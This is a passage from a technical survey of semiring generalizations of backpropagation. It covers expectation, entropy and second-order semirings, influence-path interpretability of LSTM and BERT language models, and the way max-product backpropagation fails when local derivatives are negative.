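Now suppose that each edge has a weight $p$ and a value $v$, and that the value of a path is the sum of its edges' values. The value could be 1 for every edge, for example, which makes the value of a path its length. Lifting replaces the weight $p$ by the pair $(p, pv)$. The claim is that the product of these pairs along any path is $(w, ws)$, where $w$ is the path's weight and $s$ its value. This holds for the empty path, whose pair is $(1, 0)$. If it holds for some path, then adding one more edge gives

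$$(w,\, ws) \otimes (p,\, pv) = (wp,\;\; w \cdot pv + p \cdot ws) = \big(wp,\;\; wp\,(s + v)\big),$$

so it holds for the longer path too. Adding the pairs of all paths then gives

$$(Z, R) = \Big(\sum_P w(P),\;\; \sum_P w(P)\, s(P)\Big).$$

Dividing $R$ by $Z$ gives the average path value, weighted by path weight. The generalized backward pass also computes $R$ and $Z$.

The two-stage example illustrates this when the absolute values of its local derivatives are used as weights. The two edges whose local derivatives were negative, $x \to b$ and $c \to e$, have value 1 and all the others have value 0, so the value of a path is the number of negative factors in it. The lifted labels of these two edges are $(3, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$. Node $c$ receives $(1, 0)$ from $d$ and $(2, 2)$ from $e$, so $B[c] = (3, 2)$, and $a$ and $b$ have the same pair. Node $x$ receives $(2, 0) \otimes (3, 2) = (6, 4)$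 from $a$ and $(3, 3) \otimes (3, 2) = (9, 15)$ from $b$, which add up to $(15, 19)$. Listing the paths confirms this, since those with absolute weights 2, 4, 3 and 6 have 0, 1, 1 and 2 negative factors, and $0 + 4 + 3 + 12 = 19$. The weighted average is $19/15$, or about 1.27 negative factors per path.

For EM, Eisner uses vectors as the values. The $i$-th original edge gets the vector $u_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. An edge composed from edges $i$ and $j$ gets the pair $(p_i p_j,\; p_i p_j (u_i + u_j))$, so its weight records both original edges. After any amount of composition and simplification, $R/Z$ gives the expected number of times each original edge is used.

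Transducers can also contain loops, for which Eisner sums an infinite series of pairs. If a loop has the pair $(p, r)$ with $p$ below 1, zero or more trips around it have the total

$$(1, 0) \oplus (p, r) \oplus (p, r)^2 \oplus \dots = \left(\frac{1}{1-p},\;\; \frac{r}{(1-p)^2}\right).$$

In the earlier grammar, $A$ becomes either $A$ again or the word a, each with probability 0.5. If we assign the first rule a value of 1, the loop's pair is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The series adds up to $(2, 2)$, and multiplying by $(0.5, 0)$ for the final step gives $(1, 1)$. The total probability is 1, as before, and a derivation goes around the loop once on average.

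### The same pairs carry derivatives

The rule for multiplying the pairs is much older than semiring parsing. In 1873 William Clifford introduced what are now known as dual numbers, which have the form $a + b\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon^2 = 0$. Multiplying two of them gives

$$(a + b\varepsilon)(c + d\varepsilon) = ac + (ad + bc)\,\varepsilon,$$

because the term with $\varepsilon^2$ vanishes. This is also the product rule of calculus. If $b$ and $d$ are the derivatives of $a$ and $c$ with respect to some parameter, then $ad + bc$ is the derivative of $ac$. Lifting each edge weight to $(p, p')$, where $p'$ is its derivative with respect to the parameter, therefore makes the pass return $Z$ together with the derivative of $Z$. This is forward-mode automatic differentiation of the calculation of $Z$.

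Whether the result is a derivative or an average depends only on the lifting. In the two-stage example, suppose the label 2 on $c \to e$ becomes $(2, 1)$ and every other label $p$ becomes $(p, 0)$. The pass returns $(15, 5)$. The derivative of $Z$ with respect to the label on $c \to e$ is therefore 5, so raising that label to 2.01 would raise $Z$ by 0.05. With $(2, 2)$ in place of $(2, 1)$, the pass returns $(15, 10)$, and $10/15$ is the share of the total absolute path weight that passes through this edge.

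Li and Eisner (2009), in *First- and Second-Order Expectation Semirings*, explain how derivatives and averages are connected. Since $p' = p\,(\log p)'$, a derivative is a weighted sum with $(\log p)'$ as the edge value $v$. Conversely, replacing $p'$ by $pv$ turns a program for derivatives into one for averages. In a log-linear model, each edge weight $p$ is the exponential of a weighted sum of features, so its gradient with respect to the feature weights equals $pv$ when $v$ is the edge's feature vector. The gradient of $\log Z$ is then the vector of expected feature counts, which includes the expected rule counts from the inside-outside algorithm as a special case.

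### Entropy

The Shannon entropy of a distribution measures how evenly it spreads its probability. It is zero if one path has all the probability and $\log n$ if $n$ paths are equally likely. If the paths have positive weights $w(P)$ with total $Z$, their probabilities are $w(P)/Z$, and

$$H = -\sum_P \frac{w(P)}{Z} \log \frac{w(P)}{Z} = \log Z - \frac{1}{Z} \sum_P w(P) \log w(P).$$

The last sum is a weighted sum of path values, with $\log w(P)$ as the value. It has the additive form that the semiring needs, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Setting $v = \log p$ for each edge, and thus lifting $p$ to $(p,\, p \log p)$, makes the pass return $Z$ and $R = \sum_P w(P) \log w(P)$. The entropy is then

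$$H = \log Z - \frac{R}{Z}.$$

An edge of weight zero becomes $(0, 0)$, by the usual convention that $0 \log 0 = 0$.

For two single-edge paths with probability ½ each, $Z = 1$ and $R = 2 \cdot \tfrac12 \ln \tfrac12 = -\ln 2$, so $H = 0 + \ln 2$. The weights don't have to add up to 1. Suppose one path has edges of weight 2 and 3 and the other has edges of weight 1 and 6. The first path's pair is

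$$(2,\, 2 \ln 2) \otimes (3,\, 3 \ln 3) = (6,\; 6 \ln 3 + 6 \ln 2) = (6,\, 6 \ln 6),$$

and the second path's pair is also $(6,\, 6 \ln 6)$. Their sum is $(12,\, 12 \ln 6)$, which gives $H = \ln 12 - \ln 6 = \ln 2$ again.

The laws of the expectation semiring also hold for negative numbers, but negative weights can't be used to compute entropy because they have no real logarithm and cannot be probabilities. The entropy of a network's gradient paths is therefore computed from the absolute values of the path weights.

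In 2006 Cortes, Mohri and colleagues named these pairs the "entropy semiring" in *Efficient Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata*. They used them to measure how far one distribution over strings is from another, and required that each string have at most one path. Without this condition, the entropy of the paths can differ from the entropy of the strings. For instance, if the only two paths are equally likely and produce the same string, the path entropy is $\ln 2$ but the string entropy is 0. Li and Eisner point out that computing the entropy over strings is intractable in general when several derivations can yield the same string.

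Chang, Hwang and Siohan (2023), in *Revisiting the Entropy Semiring for Neural Speech Recognition*, count the operations needed to calculate the entropy of a graph whose 35 paths are the ways to align three text tokens with four pieces of audio. Calculating it path by path takes 280 multiplications and 34 additions. With the semiring, it takes 93 multiplications, three for each of the 31 edges, and 55 additions.

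Long products can become too small for a computer to represent, so practical versions store logarithms. The second number of a pair can be negative, so Li and Eisner store each number as a sign and the logarithm of its absolute value. Chang and colleagues instead store $\log p$ and $\log(-p \log p)$, a design also meant to keep gradients stable during training. Their version requires weights of at most 1, because $-p \log p$ is negative for larger weights. Local derivatives in a neural network, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1.

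### From paths to translation forests

Li and Eisner applied the expectation semiring to machine translation, where a derivation is a tree instead of a path. Their system, Hiero, parses a Chinese sentence with a grammar whose rules produce Chinese and English at the same time. It stores the possible translations in a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join several nodes to a single node. In their toy example, four rules combine "the mat" and "a cat" into "a cat on the mat", "a cat of the mat", "the mat 's a cat" and "the mat a cat". The translations share their common parts, as in a parser's chart.

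The proof for paths carries over with little change. Joining two partial derivations with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and values $s_1$ and $s_2$ gives

$$(w_1,\, w_1 s_1) \otimes (w_2,\, w_2 s_2) = \big(w_1 w_2,\;\; w_1 w_2 (s_1 + s_2)\big),$$

whether they follow one another or sit side by side in a tree. The inside algorithm can therefore compute the expected length of a translation, with the number of English words that each rule contributes as its value. With $v = \log p$, it computes the entropy of the derivations. For Goodman's string xxx, it returns $Z = 0.2048$ and $R = 0.2048 \ln 0.1024$, and the entropy of the two derivations is again $\ln 2$.

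Variances need something more. The variance is the average of the squared value minus the square of the average, but the square of a sum is not the sum of the squares, so the squared value of a derivation cannot be built up by adding edge values. Li and Eisner's second-order expectation semiring uses four numbers $(p, r, s, t)$. Addition is again componentwise, and the product of $(p_1, r_1, s_1, t_1)$ and $(p_2, r_2, s_2, t_2)$ is

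$$\big(p_1p_2,\;\; p_1r_2 + p_2r_1,\;\; p_1s_2 + p_2s_1,\;\; p_1t_2 + p_2t_1 + r_1s_2 + r_2s_1\big).$$

The last two terms are the cross products from multiplying two sums. An edge of weight $p$ with two values $v$ and $u$ becomes $(p, pv, pu, pvu)$, and the pass returns $Z$, the weighted sums of both path values, and the weighted sum of their product. Setting $u = v$ gives the variance. In the two-stage example, with the number of negative factors as the value, the pass returns $(15, 19, 19, 31)$, so the variance is $31/15 - (19/15)^2$, or about 0.46.

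The same semiring also computes gradients of averages. Li and Eisner show that it amounts to building an expectation semiring out of pairs that are themselves elements of an expectation semiring. Its elements can be written $((p, r), (s, t))$, and if the second pair is the derivative of the first, the pass returns $Z$, $R$ and the gradients of both. The gradient of the entropy is then

$$\nabla H = \frac{\nabla Z}{Z} - \frac{Z\,\nabla R - R\,\nabla Z}{Z^2}.$$

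This makes it possible to adjust a model's parameters to raise or lower its entropy.

### The inside-outside speed-up

A single pass becomes slow if the values are long vectors. Each edge may involve only a few features, but the vector at a node combines the features of everything below it and soon has few zeros left. Eisner had already described a remedy for transducers, and Li and Eisner generalized it to hypergraphs. It comes from changing the order of summation:

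$$R = \sum_P w(P) \sum_{e \in P} v_e = \sum_e v_e \sum_{P \ni e} w(P).$$

The inner sum on the right is the total weight of all paths through edge $e$. In a graph, this is $F[u] \cdot p \cdot B[v]$ for an edge from $u$ to $v$, and in a hypergraph it is computed from the inside and outside values. The two passes now handle only ordinary numbers, and the vectors appear only in the final sum. In the two-stage example, $x \to b$ contributes $1 \cdot 3 \cdot 3 = 9$ and $c \to e$ contributes $5 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 = 10$, which gives 19 as before.

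For second-order quantities, both passes run in the first-order semiring, and only the final sum involves the long vectors. This works well if $r$ is a single number, such as the entropy, and $s$ and $t$ are gradients with thousands of coordinates. If only a few averages are needed, the single pass takes less computation because it avoids the outside pass. Large second-order results still take a lot of computation if every edge must carry a full matrix. *Higher-order Derivatives of Weighted Finite-state Machines* (2021) gives a different algorithm for finite-state machines and describes using Li and Eisner's semiring as significantly slower for this reason.

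### Minimum-risk training

Li and Eisner tested their method by training Hiero to translate Chinese into English. The standard method at the time, minimum error rate training (MERT), adjusted feature weights to raise the BLEU score of the system's most probable translations. BLEU measures the overlap of words and short phrases with reference translations. The score changes only when a different translation becomes the most probable, so it has no useful gradient, and MERT's specialized search does not scale to many features.

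Minimum-risk training instead minimizes the expected loss of a translation drawn at random from the model's distribution. This risk changes smoothly with the feature weights but can still have poor local minima, so an optional step, deterministic annealing, minimizes the risk minus $T$ times the entropy. The temperature $T$ starts high, which favors spread-out distributions, and then falls. Gradient descent on this objective needs the gradients of both the risk and the entropy, which the second-order semiring computes over the whole hypergraph. Smith and Eisner introduced the method in 2006 using only a list of the *n* best translations. BLEU is not a sum over the edges of a derivation, so the minimum-risk systems trained on an additive approximation of it, while MERT used exact BLEU.

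Li and Eisner built the translation model from about 40,000 sentence pairs of the IWSLT 2005 task. The small models had five features: one for the language model, three for the translation model and one for the number of words. The large model added about 21,000 features for single English words and word pairs. Li and Eisner trained this model in a second stage, on hypergraphs for all the training sentences, and used it to rerank the output of the first-stage system.

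| Training method | Translations considered | Features | BLEU, development set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERT | *n* best | 5 | 42.6 | 47.7 |
| Minimum risk | *n* best | 5 | 40.8 | 47.7 |
| Minimum risk with annealing | *n* best | 5 | 41.6 | 47.8 |
| Minimum risk | hypergraph | 5 | 41.3 | 48.4 |
| Minimum risk with annealing | hypergraph | 5 | 41.9 | 48.3 |
| Minimum risk | hypergraph | about 21,000 | 42.3 | 48.7 |

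The fairest test of the semiring method compares the two minimum-risk systems that use five features and no annealing. Considering the translations in the hypergraph instead of those in a list raised the test score by 0.7 points. The hypergraph systems also beat MERT on the test set by a statistically significant margin, although MERT did better on the development set used for tuning. Annealing helped on the development set but not on the test set. The paper's headline gain of 1.0 point compares the large model with MERT, so it also reflects the additional features and the second training stage. All these results come from one fairly small translation task.

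## Influence paths found by enumeration (2020–2021)

Researchers studying neural networks became interested in individual gradient paths independently of work on semirings. They already had importance scores for input features and wanted to know which internal parts of a network connected an important feature to the output.

### From input scores to internal neurons

A saliency map can show that an output is sensitive to certain pixels or words, but not which neurons make it so. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, extended gradient scores to internal neurons. They define the influence of a neuron $n$ as an average gradient,

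$$\chi_n = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\frac{\partial q}{\partial n}(z)\right],$$

where $q$ is a quantity computed from the network's output and $D$ is a distribution of inputs. The user chooses both. For example, $q$ can be the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", to find out why the network prefers one label to the other. If $D$ contains a single input, the influence is the ordinary gradient. $D$ can also cover all images of one class, or the points on a line between a neutral baseline and the actual input.

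Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier, by switching off neurons in order of influence and observing how fast the score for the predicted class fell. For neurons in a late layer, one ranking averaged over a whole class worked almost as well as a separate ranking for each image, but this was not true for pixels. A neuron can therefore play a similar role in many images even though the important pixels differ.

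However, a neuron's influence is a total over all paths from the neuron to the output. It doesn't show how information from a particular input reaches the neuron, or which path that information takes afterwards.

### Number agreement in an LSTM

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) divided influence among paths to study how a language model chooses a verb form that agrees with its subject. In "the boy near the cars greets", for example, "cars" is an attractor, a noun between the subject and verb that has the opposite grammatical number and may mislead the model.

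Their model was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time. At each word $t$, each layer updates a cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and computes an output $h_t$:

$$c_t = f_t \circ c_{t-1} + i_t \circ \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \circ \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ holds new content. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ have values between 0 and 1 and control how much the layer keeps, writes and outputs. The model has two layers of 650 units each.

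In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues had already searched the same model by setting one unit at a time to zero. Removing either of just two units consistently lowered accuracy to around chance in the harder sentences with attractors. With a plural subject and a singular noun in between, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 92% to 48%. With a singular subject and a plural noun in between, removing unit 988 lowered it from 87% to 54%.

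To trace the route to such units, Lu and colleagues took the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one as $q$. They isolated grammatical number by averaging the vectors of a noun's singular and plural forms to get a neutral noun. $D$ then consists of the points on the line from the neutral noun to the actual one. The influence of a path $P$ is its average path weight,

$$I(P) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\Bigg[\prod_{(u,v) \in P} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u}(z)\Bigg].$$

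Averaging is linear, so by Bauer's formula the influences of all paths add up to the total influence of the subject. Lu and colleagues treat each gate, candidate, cell state and output as one node with 650 coordinates, so the local derivatives are matrices. Multiplying a path's influence by the difference between the actual and the neutral noun gives a single number, the path's attribution.

If the verb directly follows the subject, there are 16 paths, because each of the two layers can be crossed in four ways, through the candidate or one of the three gates. Each additional word between the subject and verb adds paths through the memory and the previous outputs. Lu and colleagues computed the attribution of every path and ranked them. The highest-ranked path, which they call the primary path, had the same form in every type of sentence. It runs through the first layer's candidate and cell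 state to the second layer's candidate, stays in the second layer's cell state until the verb is due, and then leads to the output. The table gives its share of the total positive attribution.

| Words between subject and verb | Number of paths | Primary path's share, singular subject | Primary path's share, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 47% | 33% |
| 3, as in "near the car" | 6,946 | 10% | 5% |
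| 4, as in "near the car kindly" | 41,561 | 7% | 3% |

If 41,561 paths shared the attribution equally, each would have about 0.002%, so 3% is a lot for one path. But the other paths carry 97% of the positive attribution, so Lu and colleagues' claim that the model handles number agreement primarily on a single path depends on a further test.

In this test, they kept the candidates at the subject's position, which the primary path passes through, and replaced all the other gates and candidates between subject and verb with their average values. Accuracy was 70% with three words in between and 69% with four, compared with 87% and 96% for the full model and 50% for guessing. The primary path preserves roughly half of the accuracy above chance. The reverse test, which replaced only the subject's two candidates, lowered accuracy to 51% and 55%, but replacing a candidate also blocks every other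 path through it.

The noun between subject and verb had a primary path of the same form. This path's attribution was negative when the noun was an attractor. Replacing this noun's candidates with averages raised accuracy to 93% and 99%, above the full model's accuracy.

Lu and colleagues also split the part of the primary path that runs through the second layer's cell state into 650 paths, one per unit. The two units with the most attribution were the ones Lakretz and colleagues had found, which is good evidence that both methods detect something real. But Lakretz and colleagues call one unit singular and the other plural, and find that the network still handles short sentences when either is removed. Lu and colleagues find that both units are influential for both grammatical numbers, even in short sentences. One possible reason for the difference, which Lu and colleagues suggest, is that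 zero may not be a neutral value for a unit. Another is that a gradient measures sensitivity, whereas removing a unit tests whether the network can do without it.

Enumeration can't handle much longer distances between subject and verb, because the number of paths grows exponentially with distance. The paths can be counted easily by running the ordinary backward pass with a 1 on every edge, which reproduces all three counts in the table. With ten words between subject and verb, this method counts about 1.1 billion paths, and enumeration would have to evaluate each of them.

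### Influence patterns in BERT

BERT is a transformer, a network that processes all the tokens of a sentence in parallel, and it can predict a masked word. In each layer, several attention heads move information between tokens, while a skip connection carries each token's vector past the heads and adds it to their output. In *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021) count at least $10^6$ paths for sentences of about ten words if the nodes are the tokens' vectors after each layer. The count rises to at least $10^{11}$ if heads and skip connections are also nodes.

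They therefore evaluate sets of paths. An influence pattern is a sequence of nodes, and it stands for all paths that visit those nodes in that order. The influence of the pattern is the total influence of these paths. The chain rule makes this easy to compute. For the pattern $[s, e, t]$, it is

$$I([s, e, t]) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\left[\frac{\partial e}{\partial s}(z)\,\frac{\partial t}{\partial e}(z)\right],$$

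and each factor is an ordinary gradient that already sums over all the paths between two nodes.

The search starts with the pattern $[s, t]$, which contains every path from an input word $s$ to the output quantity $t$. It tries each token's vector after the first layer as an additional node and keeps the one that gives the pattern the most influence. It fixes this node and repeats the step for each later layer. It then chooses one head or skip connection between each pair of neighbouring nodes, which leaves a single path. If the word's total influence is negative, the search looks for the most negative influence instead. The search takes about half a minute per sentence on a six-layer BERT.

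Lu and colleagues applied the method to six kinds of grammatical agreement, with 1,000 sentences for each, and to 220 short sentences from a sentiment task. They used a 12-layer BERT for the sentiment task. Skip connections accounted for 75.4% of the choices between a head and a skip connection. A path from another word to the masked position must use a head at least once, so in a six-layer model skip connections can make up at most five of the path's six steps, or 83%. In a typical sentence, the subject's influence stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one head moved it to the masked verb. Du and colleagues later used the max-product semiring and obtained a similar result for subjects.

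Attention weights alone would not reveal most of this route, but they contain some information. In the agreement tasks, the chosen head had the largest attention weight in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among eight heads.

The single paths carried 14% to 21% of the positive influence in the agreement tasks, but only 1% in the sentiment task. To test the patterns, Lu and colleagues set all nodes outside those of the positively influential words to zero. Accuracy stayed at 96% or higher in every task with the patterns of token vectors, but was 56% to 89% with the single paths. Replacing the skip connections in the single paths with all the heads of the same layer reduced accuracy to between 48% and 58%, close to chance.

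These accuracies are inflated because the search uses the correct answer, keeping only words that favour the correct verb or label. In the gender agreement task ("himself" or "herself"), the reduced model was right 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the full model. The comparison between skip connections and heads is more informative, since both versions start from the same selection of words.

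### A graph on which the search fails

The search is greedy: it makes the best choice at each step and never revisits it. A small program shows how this can go wrong. It takes one number $s$ and computes

$$a = s,\quad b = s,\quad c = 4a + 5b,\quad d = 3a,\quad t = c + d.$$

| Path | Path weight |
|---|---|
| s → a → c → t | 4 |
| s → a → d → t | 3 |
| s → b → c → t | 5 |

The greedy search first compares $a$ with $b$. It chooses $a$ because the paths through $a$ have a total weight of $4 + 3 = 7$, while those through $b$ have a total weight of 5. It then chooses $c$ over $d$ and returns the path with weight 4. The best path has weight 5, but the search ruled it out in the first step.

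Dynamic programming avoids the mistake by comparing the best continuations instead of the totals. It works backwards from $B[t] = 1$, taking maximums instead of sums. This gives $B[c] = B[d] = 1$, then $B[a] = \max(4, 3) = 4$ and $B[b] = 5$, and then $B[s] = \max(4, 5) = 5$. Tracing the choices that produced this value gives a path through $b$.

The greedy result can be arbitrarily bad. If 100 paths of weight 1 ran through $a$ and one path of weight 99 through $b$, the search would choose $a$ and return a path of weight 1. With negative weights, strong paths can also cancel. If the two paths through $a$ had weights 8 and −6, their total would be 2, so the search would choose $b$ and miss the path with weight 8.

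Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss the best pattern. They compared the patterns it found for 100 words with 1,000 random alternatives each, and these patterns beat all or nearly all of the alternatives. The search therefore does far better than chance, but the graph has $10^{11}$ paths, so there could still be millions of better ones.

The BERT method's greedy search takes polynomial time, and its main weakness is that it may return the wrong path. Du and colleagues describe the method as taking exponential time, but that is true only of enumerating the paths. For a single input, max-product backpropagation finds the correct path in time linear in the number of edges.

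### Averaged paths and paths for one input

Lu and colleagues did not use dynamic programming. They explain that it works for simple gradients but not for their definition of influence, which averages over inputs. Even for one sentence, they average over about 50 points between a neutral baseline and the actual words.

Averaging over inputs breaks dynamic programming because the best continuation from a node can depend on the path taken to reach it. Suppose two continuations lead from a node $m$ to the output. On two inputs, the first continuation has weights 1 and 5, which average 3, and the second has weights 3 and 0, which average 1.5. Dynamic programming would keep the first and discard the second. But if the edge into $m$ has local derivative 2 on the first input and 0 on the second, the complete path through the first continuation has weights 2 and 0, which average 1, and the path through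 the second has weights 6 and 0, which average 3. The discarded continuation therefore gives the path with the higher average.

The two procedures also serve different purposes. The path with the highest average weight describes what the network tends to do, but explaining a single prediction requires the best path for that input. Suppose, for example, that three paths have weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 6 and 6 on two inputs. The third has the highest average but isn't the best on either input. Similarly, the LSTM's primary path had the highest average attribution, but in the longer sentences with plural subjects it had more attribution than a randomly chosen path only 91% to 93% of the time, so it can't have been the top path in every sentence.

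Some recent evidence supports looking for the best path in each input separately, though it comes from attention weights and not gradients. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) gives each connection between tokens in neighbouring layers a resistance, which is high if the attention weight is low. It then uses dynamic programming to find the path with the lowest total resistance, as in the tropical semiring. On 576 prompts from four language models, its scores had average rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effect of replacing each token. Scores that combine all paths did worse and mostly reflected a token's position. In these models, tokens can only draw on earlier ones, so early tokens have far more paths to the answer. With 28 layers, a token 100 positions back has about $3 \times 10^{27}$ paths, while the previous token has 28. A score based on the highest product along a path, which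 is closer to the path weight, predicted the effects less well than resistance on most datasets.

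## Max-product backpropagation: finding the highest-weight path (2023)

Du and colleagues presented max-product backpropagation in July 2023 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their backward pass takes a maximum wherever ordinary backpropagation adds, and the quantity they want is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,y)} \;\; \prod_{(u,v) \in P} \frac{\partial v}{\partial u},$$

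the weight of the top gradient path. Line 5 of the backward pass becomes

$$B[u] \leftarrow \max\Big(B[u],\;\; \frac{\partial v}{\partial u} \times B[v]\Big).$$

Each edge now takes one multiplication and one comparison, so the running time is still $O(|E|)$.

*Implementing Generalized Backpropagation*, a 2024 discussion on the developer forum of PyTorch, a neural network library, gives a small example. The function $x^2 + x$ has one path through the square, with weight $2x$, and one direct path, with weight 1. The ordinary gradient is $2x + 1$, and the max-product pass returns $\max(2x, 1)$. At $x = 1$ these are 3 and 2, and at $x = 0.1$ they are 1.2 and 1. The highest-weight path switches from the direct path to the one through the square as $x$ rises past 0.5, so a tiny change in the input near that point can change which path is selected while barely changing the maximum weight.

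The weight of a path is the derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ when every value that feeds into the path from outside stays fixed. In the two-stage example, the path x → b → c → e → y has weight 6. If $a$ and $d$ keep their current values, raising $x$ by 0.01 lowers $b$ and $c$ by 0.03 each and raises $e$ and $y$ by 0.06 each. With nothing held fixed, $y$ rises by only 0.01.

DuSell proposed a less developed form of the idea in 2018, in the course slides *Analyzing Neural Networks with Gradient Tracing*. He suggested running backpropagation with "a different semiring" to find the path that carries the most gradient. He wanted to know which components of a network help it learn, so his paths run from the training loss back to the network's weights. He compared replacing backpropagation with gradient tracing to replacing the forward algorithm for hidden Markov models with the Viterbi algorithm,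 which finds the most probable sequence of states. DuSell took the maximum of absolute values, whereas Du and colleagues kept the signs, which causes a problem.

### Negative derivatives break the distributive law

Du and colleagues define the max-product semiring over all real numbers together with $-\infty$ and $\infty$, with $-\infty$ as its zero and 1 as its one. This is not a semiring. Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the numbers, so multiplication no longer distributes over the maximum:

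$$-1 \times \max(2, 3) = -3, \qquad \max(-1 \times 2,\; -1 \times 3) = -2.$$

This failure produces a wrong answer in the two-stage example. The pass starts with $B[y] = 1$ and gives $B[d] = B[e] = 1$. Node $c$ receives 1 from $d$ and −2 from $e$, so $B[c] = 1$, and $a$ and $b$ get the same value. Node $x$ receives $2 \times 1 = 2$ from $a$ and $-3 \times 1 = -3$ from $b$, so the result is 2. The best path goes through $b$ and $e$ and has weight $-3 \times (-2) = 6$, but the pass discarded the −2 at $c$.

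$-\infty$ also fails as the semiring's zero, because zero times anything must be zero, but $-\infty$ times a negative number is $+\infty$. Suppose the two-stage program also computed $g = -c$ and never used it. No path leads from $g$ to $y$, so $B[g]$ stays at $-\infty$. The backward pass then sends $-1 \times (-\infty) = +\infty$ to $c$, and $B[x]$ becomes infinite. If the local derivative were 0 instead of −1, the product would be undefined.

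An implementation can avoid infinities by skipping nodes that don't lead to the output. The lost paths are harder to notice because, once those nodes are skipped, every $B[v]$ is the weight of an actual path from $v$ to $y$, so the result can never be too high and always looks plausible.

*The Generalized Distributive Law* (Aji and McEliece, 1999) defines the max-product semiring only on the non-negative numbers, where all the semiring laws hold, with 0 as the additive identity. The gradients in a network's graph can be negative, so an algorithm must either store more than one number at each node or remove the signs.

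### Keeping the lowest and the highest weight

Du and colleagues store more in their actual implementation, which their appendix describes. Each node keeps the most positive and the most negative path weight from itself to the output. When the backward pass crosses an edge with a negative local derivative, the two exchange roles, because a negative number times the lowest weight gives the highest. The appendix gives the rule for a single edge. With the comparison between edges written out, the whole pass is:

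```
1   for every node v:   lo[v] ← +∞,   hi[v] ← −∞
2   lo[y] ← 1,   hi[y] ← 1
3   for every node v with a path to y, from the output back to the inputs:
4       for every node u that feeds directly into v:
5           w ← ∂v/∂u
6           if w ≥ 0:    new_lo ← w × lo[v],   new_hi ← w × hi[v]
7           otherwise:   new_lo ← w × hi[v],   new_hi ← w × lo[v]
8           if new_lo < lo[u]:   lo[u] ← new_lo,   lo_next[u] ← v
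9           if new_hi > hi[u]:   hi[u] ← new_hi,   hi_next[u] ← v
```

In the two-stage example, $y$, $d$ and $e$ have the pair $(1, 1)$, with the lowest weight first. Node $c$ receives $(1, 1)$ from $d$ and $(-2, -2)$ from $e$, which gives $(-2, 1)$, and $a$ and $b$ have the same pair. The edge from $x$ to $a$ doubles it to $(-4, 2)$. The edge from $x$ to $b$ multiplies it by −3, which reverses the order of the two numbers and gives $(-3, 6)$. The result at $x$ is $(-4, 6)$, which matches the lowest and highest weights in the table of paths.

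These pairs form a true semiring with the operations

$$(l_1, h_1) \oplus (l_2, h_2) = \big(\min(l_1, l_2),\; \max(h_1, h_2)\big),$$
$$(l_1, h_1) \otimes (l_2, h_2) = (\min S,\; \max S), \quad S = \{l_1 l_2,\; l_1 h_2,\; h_1 l_2,\; h_1 h_2\}.$$

The multiplicative identity is $(1, 1)$. The additive identity, or zero, is $(+\infty, -\infty)$, which stands for "no path". The product of this zero with any element is defined to be this zero.

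The semiring laws are easiest to prove by treating each pair as a summary of a set of path weights. For finite sets of numbers, let $\oplus$ be union and let $A \otimes B$ be the set of all products of a number in $A$ and a number in $B$. Union is associative and commutative, and $\otimes$ inherits both properties from ordinary multiplication. The distributive law holds because $A \otimes (B \cup C)$ and $(A \otimes B) \cup (A \otimes C)$ contain the same products. The empty set is the zero and $\{1\}$ is the one.

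The lowest and highest elements of a union or product of two sets depend only on the lowest and highest elements of those sets. This is clear for unions. For products, fix a number $a$ from the first set. As $b$ increases over the second set, $ab$ rises, falls or stays constant, so its extremes occur at the lowest or highest $b$. The same reasoning applies to $a$, so the extremes of the product set are among the four products in $S$. Every law that holds for the sets therefore also holds for the pairs. Keeping only the maximum is not enough, because the highest element of $-1 \otimes \{2, 3\}$ is $-2$, which comes from the lowest element of $\{2, 3\}$.

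Each edge has the pair $(w, w)$, so only two of the four products are distinct, which gives lines 6 and 7. The pass takes about twice as many multiplications and comparisons as the version with a single maximum, but is still linear in the number of edges.

Operations researchers had solved the same problem 25 years earlier. In *Stochastic Optimization of Multiplicative Functions with Negative Value*, Fujita and Tsurusaki (1998) study decisions made in stages, where each action earns a reward and leads to a random new state. The goal is to maximize the expected product of the rewards. They point out that the usual recursion can fail when rewards are negative, and prove that a pair of recursions, one for the maximum and one for the minimum, gives the right answer if each uses the other's value when the reward is negative. Iwamoto's *Markov Bidecision Processes* also treats the maximum and minimum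 problems together.

Fujita and Tsurusaki also show that the best action can depend on past rewards as well as the current state. In the two-stage example, a path that reaches node $c$ through $a$ has a positive weight so far and should continue through $d$, while a path that reaches $c$ through $b$ has a negative weight and should continue through $e$.

### Using absolute values

The simpler fix is to replace every local derivative with its absolute value and use the non-negative semiring. In the two-stage example, this gives $B[c] = \max(1, 2) = 2$, then $B[a] = B[b] = 2$, and then $B[x] = \max(4, 6) = 6$.

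The answer agrees with the highest signed weight here only because the path with the largest absolute weight is positive. If the second line of the program were $b = 3x$ instead of $b = -3x$, the path weights would be 2, −4, 3 and −6. The pairs would give $(-6, 3)$, so the top gradient path would be x → b → c → d → y, with weight 3. Absolute values would still give 6, but for a path that runs through $e$ and pushes the output down. Du and colleagues mention absolute values as a variant for measuring overall impact rather than the most positive impact.

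The pairs also give the largest absolute path weight, which is always the larger of $|l|$ and $|h|$. Finding the path with the largest absolute weight is not enough to recover the pair. Multiplying the original labels along that path gives the sign of its weight, but if the sign is negative, the best positive path remains unknown.

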